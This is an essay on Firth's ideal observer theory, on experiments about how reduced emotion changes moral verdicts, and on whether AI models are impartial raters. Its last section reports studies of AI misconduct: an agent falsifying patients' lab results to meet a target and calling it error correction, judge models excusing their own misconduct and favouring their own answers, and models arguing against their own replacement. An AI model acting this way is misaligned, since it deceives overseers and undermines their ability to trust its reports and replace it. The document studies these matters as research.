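Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, partly because passion motivates action. Motivation matters less for an idealized rater, who only has to reach a verdict that an AI system will then carry out. Campbell reports that the philosopher Jonathan Harrison also disagreed with Firth about dispassion, since sympathy stirs passions in Smith's spectator. Rankin, however, reads Harrison as requiring dispassion.

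### What compassion contributes

Firth claims that knowledge and disinterest can supply whatever love and compassion would add to a judgment. A compassionate nurse understands what the illness is like, notices when a patient is in pain, doesn't put her own convenience first, and wants the pain to stop. Omniscience and omnipercipience would give Firth's observer the same understanding and attention, and disinterest would keep personal convenience out of the decision. But nothing on Firth's list of traits would make the observer want the pain to stop, unless ordinary human goodwill survives the loss of emotion.

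Giubilini and Savulescu defend a similar view for their AI advisor. They argue that the functions certain emotions perform, rather than emotion itself, shape moral judgments, and that software could perform these functions better. The user gives the advisor values to apply, so it isn't indifferent in practice. If the user cares about animals, for example, the advisor looks for a restaurant that treats them well. An idealized rater has no user to supply this concern, so a developer has to include it in the specification.

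The concern needn't be an emotion. Campbell gives the example of a friend who hates beetroot but sometimes buys him beetroot chips. The friend knows that Campbell likes them and wants him to have what he likes, and doesn't have to imagine enjoying them himself. A rater could similarly want patients to live longer without feeling anything about it.

A steady desire for everyone to live longer may fall short of caring about the patients. Campbell quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who argues that someone who cares about a person will tend to feel sad on their behalf when they suffer. Someone who only wants the person to benefit might merely be disappointed. Campbell leans toward including this richer kind of care in an ideal observer but doesn't insist on it. The desire for everyone to live longer is probably enough for choosing between two treatment plans. It might not be enough for judging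 how a doctor should break the news to the third group, because a good answer could include the right amount of sadness.

Strong dispassion can therefore be defended against the charge of indifference, but only if the observer also wants people to do well. Philosophers sometimes add this trait without noticing. Campbell points out that Hare once described the ideal observer as "equally benevolent" toward everyone affected and cited only Firth, whose list of the observer's traits doesn't include benevolence.

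### Imagining suffering without feeling anything

Firth's omnipercipient observer has to picture every consequence as vividly as if perceiving it. To explain why, Firth mentioned a common suggestion that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they can't imagine strangers' joys and sorrows as vividly. But a vivid picture usually changes how people treat strangers by making them feel something. If the observer feels nothing, it's unclear what picturing the consequences vividly adds to knowing them.

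Hume thought that when someone imagines a good or an evil more vividly, their passions become more violent. Smith agreed that imagining another person's torment makes us feel something similar but weaker. In human beings, then, a more vivid imagination tends to mean less dispassion. An observer with a fully vivid imagination and complete dispassion would not be otherwise normal.

An observer who has no emotions but vividly imagines other people's experiences may be impossible or merely unusual, depending on what the observer has to imagine. Pain is a sensation, so the observer might imagine it without any emotion. But dread is an emotion, and if vividly imagining a patient's dread involves feeling a little of it, an observer with no emotions can't do so. A defender of Firth could say that imagining dread isn't the same as dreading something. That reply is convincing if the observer only has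 to picture a frightened patient from the outside, but less so if the observer has to imagine what the fear is like for the patient. Campbell notes that Firth sometimes writes as if the first kind of imagining were enough, but that only the second seems important for understanding morality.

Experienced doctors and nurses often understand a patient's pain very well without being upset by it, but this is closer to calm than to having no emotion. If Hume is right that repetition makes passions fade, the hundredth patient's suffering may also be less vivid to them than the first patient's was.

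A better imagination could also remove some of the distortion that makes dispassion attractive. In a passage from Smith that Campbell quotes, a mother hears her sick baby moaning. She combines the baby's real helplessness with her own awareness of it and her terror about what might happen next, and imagines complete misery. A baby can't dread the future, so part of the misery she imagines is her own. An omnipercipient rater would imagine only what the baby feels, and any resulting pity would better match the baby's suffering.

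Other versions of ideal observer theory give up either dispassion or omnipercipience. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, says that the observer's traits often include an "affective awareness" of everyone's point of view, which is hard to combine with strong dispassion. Campbell keeps knowledge and benevolence but drops omnipercipience. He argues that an observer who already cares about people's welfare only needs to know how much each experience affects it. This version is easier to specify, but it assumes that someone can know how bad an experience is without knowing what it is like.

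### Pity for the third group

Suppose the rater in the treatment case averages years of life, but pity leads them to count the third group twice. Plan A then scores (10 + 10 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 5.5 and plan B scores 6, so the rater chooses plan B. Without pity, plan A scores 7 and the rater chooses it. The table shows the effect of each condition on two kinds of pity, both strong enough to double the third group's weight.

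| Condition on the rater | Quiet pity for anyone with one year left | Violent pity for one patient, a former neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| No emotions aimed at individuals | B | A |
| Calm emotions only | B | Depends on how much weight the pity has once it is calm |
| Emotions add no weight | A | A |
| No emotions at all | A | A |

The last two conditions lead to the same choices here, so a developer who wants to keep pity out of the weighting doesn't need a rater who feels nothing. This agreement doesn't make plan A right, since a rater who thought the worst-off should come first would choose plan B under every condition, provided that belief didn't depend on an emotion.

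Pity is evidence of a reason when it responds to something important that the rater has left out. A rater who averages years ignores how little the third group has, so pity for that group may be a sign of this omission. The rater can then account for it explicitly, for instance by averaging the square roots of the years, so that an extra year counts for more when it goes to someone who has fewer. Giving the third group still more weight out of pity would need another reason.

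To see how this can go wrong, suppose plan A gave the first two groups 12 years instead of 10.

| How the rater scores the plans | Plan A (12, 12 and 1 years) | Plan B (6, 6 and 6 years) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years | 8.33 | 6 | A |
| Average years, third group counted 1.5 times | 7.29 | 6 | A |
| Average of square roots | 2.64 | 2.45 | A |
| Average of square roots, third group counted 1.5 times | 2.41 | 2.45 | B |

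The choice changes only if the rater makes both adjustments. If the rater makes both because the third group has so little time left, they have counted one reason twice and shouldn't choose plan B on that basis. If they add the extra weight because the hospital has wronged these patients in the past, that is a second reason, and plan B may be right.

Swapping the groups' circumstances helps to show what a rater's pity responds to. If the first group had only a year left instead of the third, a rater who pitied people for having little time would pity the first group. A rater who still pitied the third group, perhaps after seeing photographs of them, would be responding to something else. A rater who passes this test could still be double-counting, because they may already have allowed for the shortage of time.

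An omniscient rater has less need of pity as evidence, since pity can't reveal any fact the rater doesn't already know. But knowing all the facts doesn't settle how much more a year of life should count for someone who has only one. Sentimentalists would say the answer has to come from a feeling, and the obvious candidate is pity, in the calm form that Hume said people mistake for reason. If so, a rater who weights years with a square root instead of consulting pity still relies on pity to justify that weighting.

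## How moral verdicts change when emotion is reduced

Whether emotions distort moral judgment is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied it by testing people who feel less emotion than usual. These include people with brain injuries that blunt compassion, people who have taken a drug that slows the heart, and people reading in a foreign language. Most of this research uses dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which killing one person would save several. Whatever a person's reasons, psychologists usually call approving of the killing "utilitarian" and rejecting it "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

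### Brain injuries

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to generate emotions, particularly social ones such as compassion and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six adults who had damage to both sides of this region with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients' intelligence was largely intact, but they showed much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than other people, and their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures.

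Participants said whether they would do something harmful to achieve some good. The patients' answers did not differ significantly from other people's when the harm was indirect, as in turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. They did differ on 13 dilemmas about direct harm that divided the other participants, such as whether to smother your own baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 30% chance of agreeing to 67%.

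The patients still took harm into account. All six refused to abandon a baby merely to avoid the burden of caring for it, and they refused in seven other cases where almost everyone agreed. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit rules, one that forbids harming people and another that favors saving as many as possible. When the two rules conflict, most people's horror at the act helps them decide, and the patients felt less of it.

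Six patients is a small group, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies with consistent results. The participants in those studies had similar damage, other frontal injuries, or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

Still, these patients are not dispassionate in Firth's sense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently because they control their anger poorly. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple loss of emotional response can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients feel less for strangers in a story but lose their temper when someone treats them badly. If so, the injury weakens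 an emotion that serves other people and leaves one that serves the patient, nearly the reverse of what Firth wanted.

The injury also seems to impair moral judgment. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, reports that these patients judge mainly by outcomes and neglect intentions. A rater with this injury might not object much to a nurse who tries to poison a patient and fails, because the attempt caused no harm.

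Damage to other regions can have the opposite effect. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) studied people with damage to part of the amygdala, which also helps to process emotion. The participants refused to sacrifice one person even when thousands of lives were at stake. The study included only five people with this damage, according to Utrecht University's *People with damage to small area of the brain lack willingness*.

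McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, which helps people remember and imagine scenes, approved of fewer sacrifices than comparison participants. Skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused than usual during the task. This fits the idea that arousal makes people reject sacrifices, but fits less well with Hume's view that a more vivid imagination makes passions more violent.

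### Drugs and foreign languages

Researchers can assign drugs at random, which they can't do with brain injuries. In the double-blind study *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) gave 40 healthy volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure and stage fright. Propranolol lowered heart rate but did not change reported mood.

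People given propranolol found direct harm less acceptable than the placebo group did, although Terbeck and colleagues had expected them to approve of more killings. The difference was fairly large, at 0.72 standard deviations. Propranolol had no clear effect on judgments of indirect harm. It also made people more decisive, with 29% of their answers near the middle of the scale, compared with 41% in the placebo group. Terbeck and colleagues suspect that the drug increased people's aversion to harming others, since other studies show that it reduces aggression. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis left out three extreme scores from the placebo group, so it needs a larger replication.

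In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin. The volunteers became more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally striking, and the effect was stronger in people with more empathy. The researchers concluded that citalopram had strengthened an emotional response, the aversion to personally harming someone. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a less emotional rater would decide. But together with the propranolol result, it suggests that someone can have less bodily arousal and more aversion to harm.

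Lorazepam, a sedative, comes closer to reducing negative emotion in general. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* reports two studies, of 41 and 31 people, in which the drug affected what people said they would do but not what they considered permissible. Propranolol, by contrast, changed what people found acceptable but not what they said they would do. An idealized rater only has to say whether a decision is right, so evidence about acceptability is more relevant than evidence about what people would do. The patients with prefrontal damage answered questions about what they would do.

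Using a foreign language is a milder way to create emotional distance. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people made substantially more utilitarian choices in a foreign language than in their own, and attributed this to a weaker emotional response. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) tested that explanation. A foreign language weakened people's emotions when they considered either pushing someone off a footbridge or diverting a trolley, but it changed their verdicts only about the footbridge, and the drop in emotion didn't account for that change. The paper suggests instead that people find it harder to call moral and social norms to mind in a foreign language.

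The effect also looks smaller now. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies and found a reliable effect only for direct harm. Even that effect was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

| Condition | What happened to emotion | Approval of harming one person to save several |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Less compassion and guilt, more anger when provoked | Much higher for direct harm |
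| Hippocampal damage | More arousal during the task | Lower |
| Propranolol | Slower heart rate, same reported mood | Lower for direct harm |
| Citalopram | Probably more aversion to causing harm | Lower for emotionally striking harm |
| Lorazepam | Less negative emotion | No change in what people judged permissible |
| Foreign language | Weaker emotional response | Very slightly higher for direct harm |

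### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

One person might approve of pushing the man off the footbridge because all six people matter equally to them, and another because none of the six matters very much. Both give the same answer in an experiment, but only the first has equal concern for everyone.

Research on psychopathic traits suggests that the second kind of person is fairly common. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of more sacrifices tended to have less empathic concern and more of the callous traits that psychologists call primary psychopathy. They were also more lenient about wrongdoing in business, which a real concern for the greater good wouldn't explain.

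The links between psychopathic traits and moral judgments are modest. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports a correlation of 0.12 between psychopathy and approval of sacrificing one person to save others in a Chinese sample, which means that either one accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted what they said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. Most people who approve of pushing someone to their death to save others are not psychopaths, but their approval is poor evidence that they are impartial.

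Kahane and colleagues later built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes separately. Introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, it has nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. One of these is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and another is that it is wrong to favor people close to us. The other four measure instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people in order to help more. One of these is that it is right to harm an innocent person when necessary to help several others.

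Suppose Ana gives every statement about beneficence a 6 and every statement about harm a 2, while Ben does the opposite. Ana's average across all nine statements is 4.2 and Ben's is 3.8. Their overall scores are similar, even though Ana would give up a kidney but wouldn't push a stranger, and Ben would do the reverse.

People like Ana and Ben are not rare. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, willingness to sacrifice others (instrumental harm) is either unrelated to impartial concern for others (impartial beneficence) or goes with less of it, and people who have given a kidney to a stranger have more empathic concern than average. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports that people who scored high on instrumental harm were more willing to give some patients priority for ventilators and to relax animal protections to develop a vaccine sooner, while people who scored high on impartial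 beneficence generally opposed both.

The scale shows that people who approve of more sacrifices aren't necessarily more impartial. Evidence from brain injuries gives some support to the claim that people with less emotion, at least less compassion and guilt, approve of more sacrifices. But among ordinary people, those who care most about strangers tend to feel more for others.

Much of this evidence compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person lost their emotions. Most of the experiments on brain injury and drugs predate the Oxford utilitarianism scale and measured only willingness to harm. The scale also defines impartiality strictly. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* notes that only one of the five statements about beneficence concerns impartiality itself. Someone who follows Hooker and thinks that impartially chosen rules let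 parents favor their children would disagree with that statement and score lower.

### How much distortion there is to remove

If emotions unrelated to a case greatly affected moral verdicts, a developer would have a strong practical reason to want a dispassionate rater. For years the best evidence that they do came from studies of disgust. Psychologists reported that a bad smell, a dirty desk or a disgusting film made people judge unrelated wrongdoing more harshly.

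*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would be harsher than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.17 in published experiments but 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favored positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this, the effect disappeared.

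Even the original figure may be too high. Some experiments used a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. Viewers may disapprove of the addict, or of the psychologist who made them watch, and that disapproval could carry over to their next answer even if disgust itself had no effect.

Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgment more than disgusting pictures did. In an influential 2011 experiment, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water while judging six stories, including ones about shoplifting and a man who eats his dead dog. People given the bitter drink judged more harshly than people given water, by 1.09 standard deviations. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*.

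| Drink | How disgusting people found it (1–7) | How wrong they judged the acts (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter herbs | 5.8 | 70.7 |
| Water | 1.4 | 68.9 |
| Sweet punch | 2.0 | 71.3 |

The bitter drink disgusted people but made almost no difference to their judgments. In one analysis, people who drank it were slightly harsher than people who drank water. But people who drank the punch were at least as harsh, and few of them found it disgusting. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two further experiments, with 87 and 510 people, that also favored the conclusion that disgust has no effect.

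People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 across studies with 72,443 participants, but that doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that stern people may notice more dirt, since much of the filth people encounter results from somebody breaking a rule. Researchers haven't settled the question, and *bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) raises the possibility that "moral disgust" is only a figure of speech.

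A developer therefore has little reason to fear that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad lunch, will change a rater's verdicts. But experiments with bitter drinks don't test disgust at the people whose treatment the rater is judging, as when a rater recoils from patients because of their sores.

### From patients and volunteers to an idealized rater

None of the people in these studies is much like an idealized rater, who knows every relevant fact and reasons well. A patient with prefrontal damage has lost some emotions, kept others and become worse at taking account of intentions. A volunteer on propranolol is an ordinary person whose pulse has been slowed by a drug. Their verdicts show what happens when someone feels less but knows no more. Full knowledge could reduce or reverse the effect. For example, people using a foreign language may approve of more sacrifices because norms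 don't come to mind. If so, a rater who overlooks nothing wouldn't change in the same way.

The evidence does suggest that different kinds of dispassion can change moral verdicts in opposite directions. Propranolol produces something like Hume's calm, while prefrontal damage partially and roughly approximates having no emotions. Calm seems to make people less willing to approve of direct harm, and the brain damage makes them more willing to inflict it. A developer who asks for a "dispassionate" rater without saying which kind could get either verdict on the footbridge dilemma.

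Reducing emotion might not change the verdict in the treatment case at all. Choosing plan A means giving some patients less of a drug, which is much more like diverting a boxcar than pushing a man to his death. Neither prefrontal damage nor propranolol clearly changed verdicts on indirect harm, though with samples this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. But the large effects of reduced emotion all involve violence at close range, which is absent from most of the decisions a developer would want an idealized rater to judge.

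When a verdict does change, someone still has to decide whether it has improved. In the philosophical debate about citalopram, John Harris and Sarah Chan worried that making people more averse to harming others would have bad effects. Their example was Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the others stayed seated because they were afraid, not because they thought stopping the terrorist would be wrong, and that the citalopram experiments concerned harm to innocent people. More data on citalopram might show who is right about Schuringa, but it wouldn't show how averse to harming innocent people a good judge should be.

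### Greene's argument and Berker's reply

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene thinks that experiments can discredit some moral intuitions. In his theory, fast emotional responses usually lead people to judge against harming someone, while slower reasoning usually leads them to favor saving more people. He compares emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings and reasoning to its manual mode. In his view, the automatic settings work well in familiar situations, but people shouldn't rely on them for problems that neither evolution nor culture nor their own experience has prepared them for.

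The footbridge is his main example. People object more to pushing the man than to dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, although he dies in both cases and the same five people live. Greene argues roughly as follows:

1. The intuition against pushing is sensitive to whether the killer uses muscular force on the victim.
2. Whether the killer uses muscular force doesn't matter morally.
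3. So people should give the intuition less weight.

The American philosopher Selim Berker replied to an earlier version of this argument in a 2009 article, "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience". In that version the suspect feature was "up close and personal" harm rather than force, but his objection applies to both. The second premise is a moral claim that no brain scan can establish. Once someone accepts it, the scans add little, because anyone can find out what an intuition is sensitive to by comparing verdicts on pairs of cases.

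Berker also rejected two quick arguments for dismissing moral intuitions. Dismissing an intuition because it comes from emotion assumes that emotions are a poor guide to morality, which is the point in dispute. Dismissing it because evolution shaped it would also count against people's concern for saving lives, which evolution presumably shaped too.

Greene accepted in 2014 that his argument needs a moral premise, but he thinks the premise can be much less controversial than the conclusion. If researchers found that jurors give harsher sentences to defendants of one race, nearly everyone would agree that race shouldn't matter, and the finding would be a good reason to distrust those sentences. This is a fair answer, though the claim that muscular force shouldn't matter is more disputable than the claim about race. A defender of the intuition might say that it responds to using a person as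 a tool, which many philosophers think matters. But dropping the man through the trapdoor also uses him as a tool, and people object to that less, so the comparison supports Greene.

Greene's theory of two processes faces stronger objections than this argument does. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave. If half the participants approve of diverting a trolley, half may have reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule, or everyone may have answered at random. Greene's best-known brain scans, from 2001, compared kinds of dilemma rather than kinds of answer, so they don't show that approving and refusing involve different parts of the brain. The propranolol result also counts against the theory, since Terbeck and colleagues had used the theory to predict the opposite. But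 Greene's first premise requires only that people's verdicts respond to force, which could be true even if people don't have two separate processes.

Greene's method can therefore help a developer, within the limits that Berker describes. Suppose raters choose plan B more often after seeing photographs of only the third group. Most people would agree that patients don't deserve more years because someone photographed them, so the developer has a good reason to show photographs of everyone or of no one. If raters chose plan B less often after taking propranolol, the developer would learn that arousal had led them to give the third group's claim more weight, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

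## Whether AI systems are impartial and dispassionate raters

An AI model has no family to favor, no pay that depends on its verdict, and no bodily arousal to affect its judgment. It may therefore seem to have impartiality and dispassion, Firth's two non-epistemic traits, without any effort to set its interests or feelings aside. This matters because AI models now do much of the rating that people used to do, since they can read thousands of answers from several systems at a reasonable cost and people can't.

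### An advisor modeled on Firth's observer

Giubilini and Savulescu designed their artificial moral advisor around AI's apparent impartiality and dispassion. They describe software that gathers facts, checks each option against the user's moral criteria, and recommends the best fit. Users who can't state their criteria answer questions about sample cases, and the advisor works out rules from the answers. A panel of moral experts sets limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing.

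The advisor has no emotions, so Giubilini and Savulescu have to explain what could replace the four functions that emotions serve in human judgment. Emotions stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and they draw attention to features of a situation that may matter morally. Software can do the calculations and flag the features. Emotions may also be what approval consists of, as Hume thought, and Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the advisor can't replace approval. Finally, emotions move people to act on their judgments. For this function, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest only indirect help, such as sensors that warn users about emotional states likely to distort their decisions.

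So the user has to supply the advisor's approval and loyalties, and Giubilini and Savulescu don't count an instruction to favor someone as a flaw in the advisor. A company that used the advisor to rate its own products would be the user, so it could ask for verdicts that served its interests, as long as they stayed within the experts' limits.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object to both the limits and the reliance on users' values. Any set of limits favors some moral principles over others. A ban on racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such exceptions to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day.

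Their second objection is that people don't have one stable set of values to give the advisor. What someone thinks is right varies with the wording of the question and with recent experience, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. People are never free of bias, so there is no time when they could enter their true values. An advisor without emotions could therefore store whatever its user felt on the day they set it up and apply it consistently for years.

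Liu and colleagues also doubt that people would use the advice as intended. Some would ignore it or follow it only when they already agreed, while others might follow it so readily that they lost the skill of judging for themselves. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) worry that the advisor could become an echo chamber for its user's moral views.

Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice can make people reconsider. If the advisor tells a professed utilitarian to give half their income to charity, they might decide to give a third, or might abandon utilitarianism. This works for someone who reads each piece of advice and notices the conflict, but it offers little protection when a system produces thousands of ratings that nobody reads one by one.

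### Models that prefer their own answers

Language models can now do much of what Giubilini and Savulescu imagined, so researchers can test whether the models are disinterested. The simplest test is to have a model judge its own work.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight recent models 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without seeing which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers calculated

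bias = (average rank from the seven other models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other models do on average, so if the others place the answer fifth and its author places it third, the bias is 2. Because the models all rank the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

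It isn't clear that this bias reflects a stake. When Ansari and colleagues labeled each answer with its author, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. If a model had a stake in its own answers, the labels should have increased the bias, unless the model was correcting for the appearance of bias. Taste is a more likely explanation. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave higher ratings than people did to text the models could easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own writing easily. Liking a certain style is a general interest in Firth's sense, so the biased model would be more like the poor elitist than the rater with a sick mother.

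The explanation matters less to a developer who uses one model both to write answers and to rate them. Training would then reinforce the model's habits, good and bad, whatever the reason it rates them highly.

Evidence that models favor others from the same family, meaning those that share a developer and a design, is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can mistake a real difference in quality for bias, since a family's answers may be better.

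- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every model favored its own output, and one, LLaVA-1.5-13B, also tended to favor its successors.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and LLaMA models were 3.8% and 2.6% more favorable to smaller models from their own families than other judges were. A large Qwen model was 2.8% less favorable to its own.
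- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of judges going easier on their own families.

The type of question may explain some of this variation. A judge has more discretion when choosing the best of eight competent medical answers than when deciding whether an answer would endanger a child.

Misconduct is a harder test, because a model might have more reason to excuse its own. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks where breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a target. In one task, a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients but the database held only 30. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 to make them qualify, and described this as correcting errors.

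Four models from 2026 then scored how badly each system had behaved, and the median was the final score. The same four models had also done the tasks, producing 318 usable runs. Li and colleagues excluded each model's scores for its own runs from the main results, then checked the effect of including them. Including them changed the classification of only 6 of the 318 runs (1.9%), but all six changes reclassified a model's own misconduct as acceptable.

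The figure is low partly because a median limits the influence of any single judge. Taken individually, three of the four models found misconduct in their own runs less often than the other judges did, by 2.5 to 5 percentage points. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.7, had committed no misconduct. The outside judges found misconduct in 101 of the other three models' runs, and those models still recognized it in 91 of these when they later judged their own conduct.

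### Voting on a replacement

None of those models stood to lose anything by condemning its own work. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave models an apparent stake and in effect applied the swap test. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, someone must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same test scores, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement.

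A model could pass by accepting every upgrade, or by rejecting small ones in both roles. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when in the role of the old system, and installing the new one when in the role of the new one. Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

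The models' explanations resembled those of the plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit experiments. The models brought up switching costs and risks that nobody had mentioned when they were in the role of the system in use, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were in the role of the replacement. The reversals were most common when the replacement was only slightly better, which left the most room for argument. Describing the replacement as a continuation of the same system reduced the reversals, and describing it as a competitor increased them.

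However, the stake came from a few lines of instructions. A model told that it is the system in use may take this as a request to play that role and argue for that side. The reversals also became less common when models reasoned longer before answering. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons step by step reversed itself in 33% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. This pattern fits careless role-playing at least as well as it fits a settled desire to survive.

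A rater that fails the swap test is unreliable, whatever the cause. If a developer asks a model whether its successor is safe enough to release, the answer could depend on whether the developer mentions that the successor will replace the model. A capable model may infer this from context even if the developer leaves it out.

### Strangers, friends and relatives

A model with no stake might still fail to count everyone equally. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* by giving 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire that measures impartial beneficence separately from willingness to harm some people to help a greater number. They asked each question in six ways, including with the scale reversed, and repeated each version ten times. The table compares some of their results with those of 282 members of the public from an earlier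 study.

| | Impartial beneficence (1–7) | Instrumental harm (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Most of the models resembled Ana, who would give up a kidney but wouldn't push a stranger. Ten of the 14 that answered consistently about beneficence scored significantly higher than the public on it, and nine of the 11 that answered consistently about harm scored significantly lower. But the highest beneficence scores came mainly from small models. GPT-4 matched the public, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below it. A model also sacrifices nothing by agreeing that people should donate kidneys. All of these models are at least two years old, so the results are a weak guide to current ones.

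Specific cases are a better test than general statements. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime, such as an assault or a burglary. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The models answered three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

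Every model judged reporting to be right in nearly all conditions, with median rates above 90%. But the models predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. On a sample of 80 cases, these predictions agreed fairly well with the decisions of four human annotators. The models' answers about what they themselves would do followed their judgments about what is right, not their predictions about people. The models evidently had information about loyalty but gave it little weight.

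This differs slightly from equal concern. For the reasons Hooker gives, an impartial rater could approve of rules that excuse a mother from reporting her son for shoving someone in a hallway. The models may just have been applying a rule that witnesses should report crimes.

Relationships affected models' judgments more when they were a reason to rescue someone. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. In another version, the hostages are "your family". Changes of this kind made most models more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

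Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. A family tie or similar relationship raised people's willingness to break the rule by 12 percentage points, more than any other change did. For the models, it had the smallest average effect of the three changes tested, and spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule had the largest.

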